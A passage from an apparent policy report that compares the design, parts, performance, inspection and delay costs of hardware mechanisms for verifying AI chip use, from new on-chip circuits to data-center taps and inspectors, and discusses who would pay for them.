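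The owner of a new data center could plan the cable routes, taps and sealed racks during construction, even if chip designers were still years from finishing new circuits. Epoch AI estimates that building a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years.

### Whether cost rises with depth

The table compares four kinds of mechanism, from the deepest checking logic to the shallowest. "No figure" means the sources give no usable number.

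| Cost | New circuits in the chip | Firmware and existing features | Separate processor in an enclosure | Taps, trusted cluster and inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design work | 18 months to 4 years at leading firms (estimate); no figure in dollars | No figure | 52–92 person-years (sum of estimates) | A small team for a few months, for a demonstration (estimate) |
| Parts | 0.5–1% of the transistors (estimate) | None | No figure | €22.5 million of hard drives per 100,000 GPUs (estimate) |
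| Lost performance | No figure | 1.0–7.5% when answering requests (measured); no figure for training | 0.5% to encrypt network traffic (estimate); no figure for the checks | No figure |
| Power and cooling | No figure | No figure | The wall must let out up to 1,200 watts per chip; no figure for the cost | No figure |
| Repairs | No figure | Probably little change | Up to 0.15 faults per chip per year inside the seal (estimate) | Probably little change |
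| Inspection staff | Few, if the verifier trusts the maker | Few, if the verifier trusts the maker | Enough to check a sample of seals; no figure | $1.2 million a year for a team of five (assumed) |
| Secrets disclosed | The chip's design, if the verifier distrusts the maker | Code and data, unless software does the checking | Few, if the processor does the checking | Samples of the work, inside the trusted cluster |
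| Delay | 3.7–7.9 years (estimate) | None for existing features; 2–4 years for new firmware (estimate) | 2–4 years (estimate) | None for inspections; a few years for the rest (estimate) |

The figures don't support a general rule that cost rises with depth. Firmware can run on the die, and sending out an update costs almost nothing per chip. Petrie considers firmware the fastest way to deploy an off-switch with hardware protection. New circuits may also be cheap per chip. Their main drawbacks are that they take years to arrive and need the designer's consent, which would be true of almost any change to the silicon, however small.

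Facility systems require no changes to the chip but need equipment and staff at every site. If a circuit added 0.5% to the price of a B200, it would cost $375 per chip, and the circuits for 12,800 chips would cost as much as four years of the five-person inspection team. Inspectors would then be cheaper than circuits only at sites with more chips than that, not counting the taps and the trusted cluster. The cheaper depth could therefore differ between a country with three huge data centers and one with 300 small ones.

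Cost rises with depth for encryption and interlocks. A designer can limit both costs by putting only the checking logic deep in the chip and placing the barrier around the whole rack.

### Who pays

The chip designer pays to write, test and sign firmware, while the operator bears any loss of speed. For new silicon, the designer pays years in advance and has to recover the money from buyers. CNAS suggests that the US Commerce Department could encourage this work without spending public money, by promising access to export markets to companies that add agreed security features. It also proposes that NIST coordinate funding for research outside the chip companies, for example on tamper-proof enclosures.

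Some of the spending would also serve other purposes. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop tamper-resistant hardware anyway to protect their models from theft. O'Gara and colleagues write that chip companies could use the mechanisms to enforce their own terms of sale, for instance against customers who build AI clusters from cheaper gaming chips.

At the data center, the operator would probably pay to store its original data, escort inspectors and keep spare chips. The verifier would pay for its inspectors and for the computers in the trusted cluster. Under a treaty between two states that both have large data centers, each state would pay as an operator at home and as a verifier abroad.

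A foreign chip buyer would have less reason to share the cost. It would pay more for a chip that does the same work and can report on its owner, so it might look for a supplier elsewhere. The exporting state may have to offer something in return, such as permission to buy chips whose export it would otherwise block.
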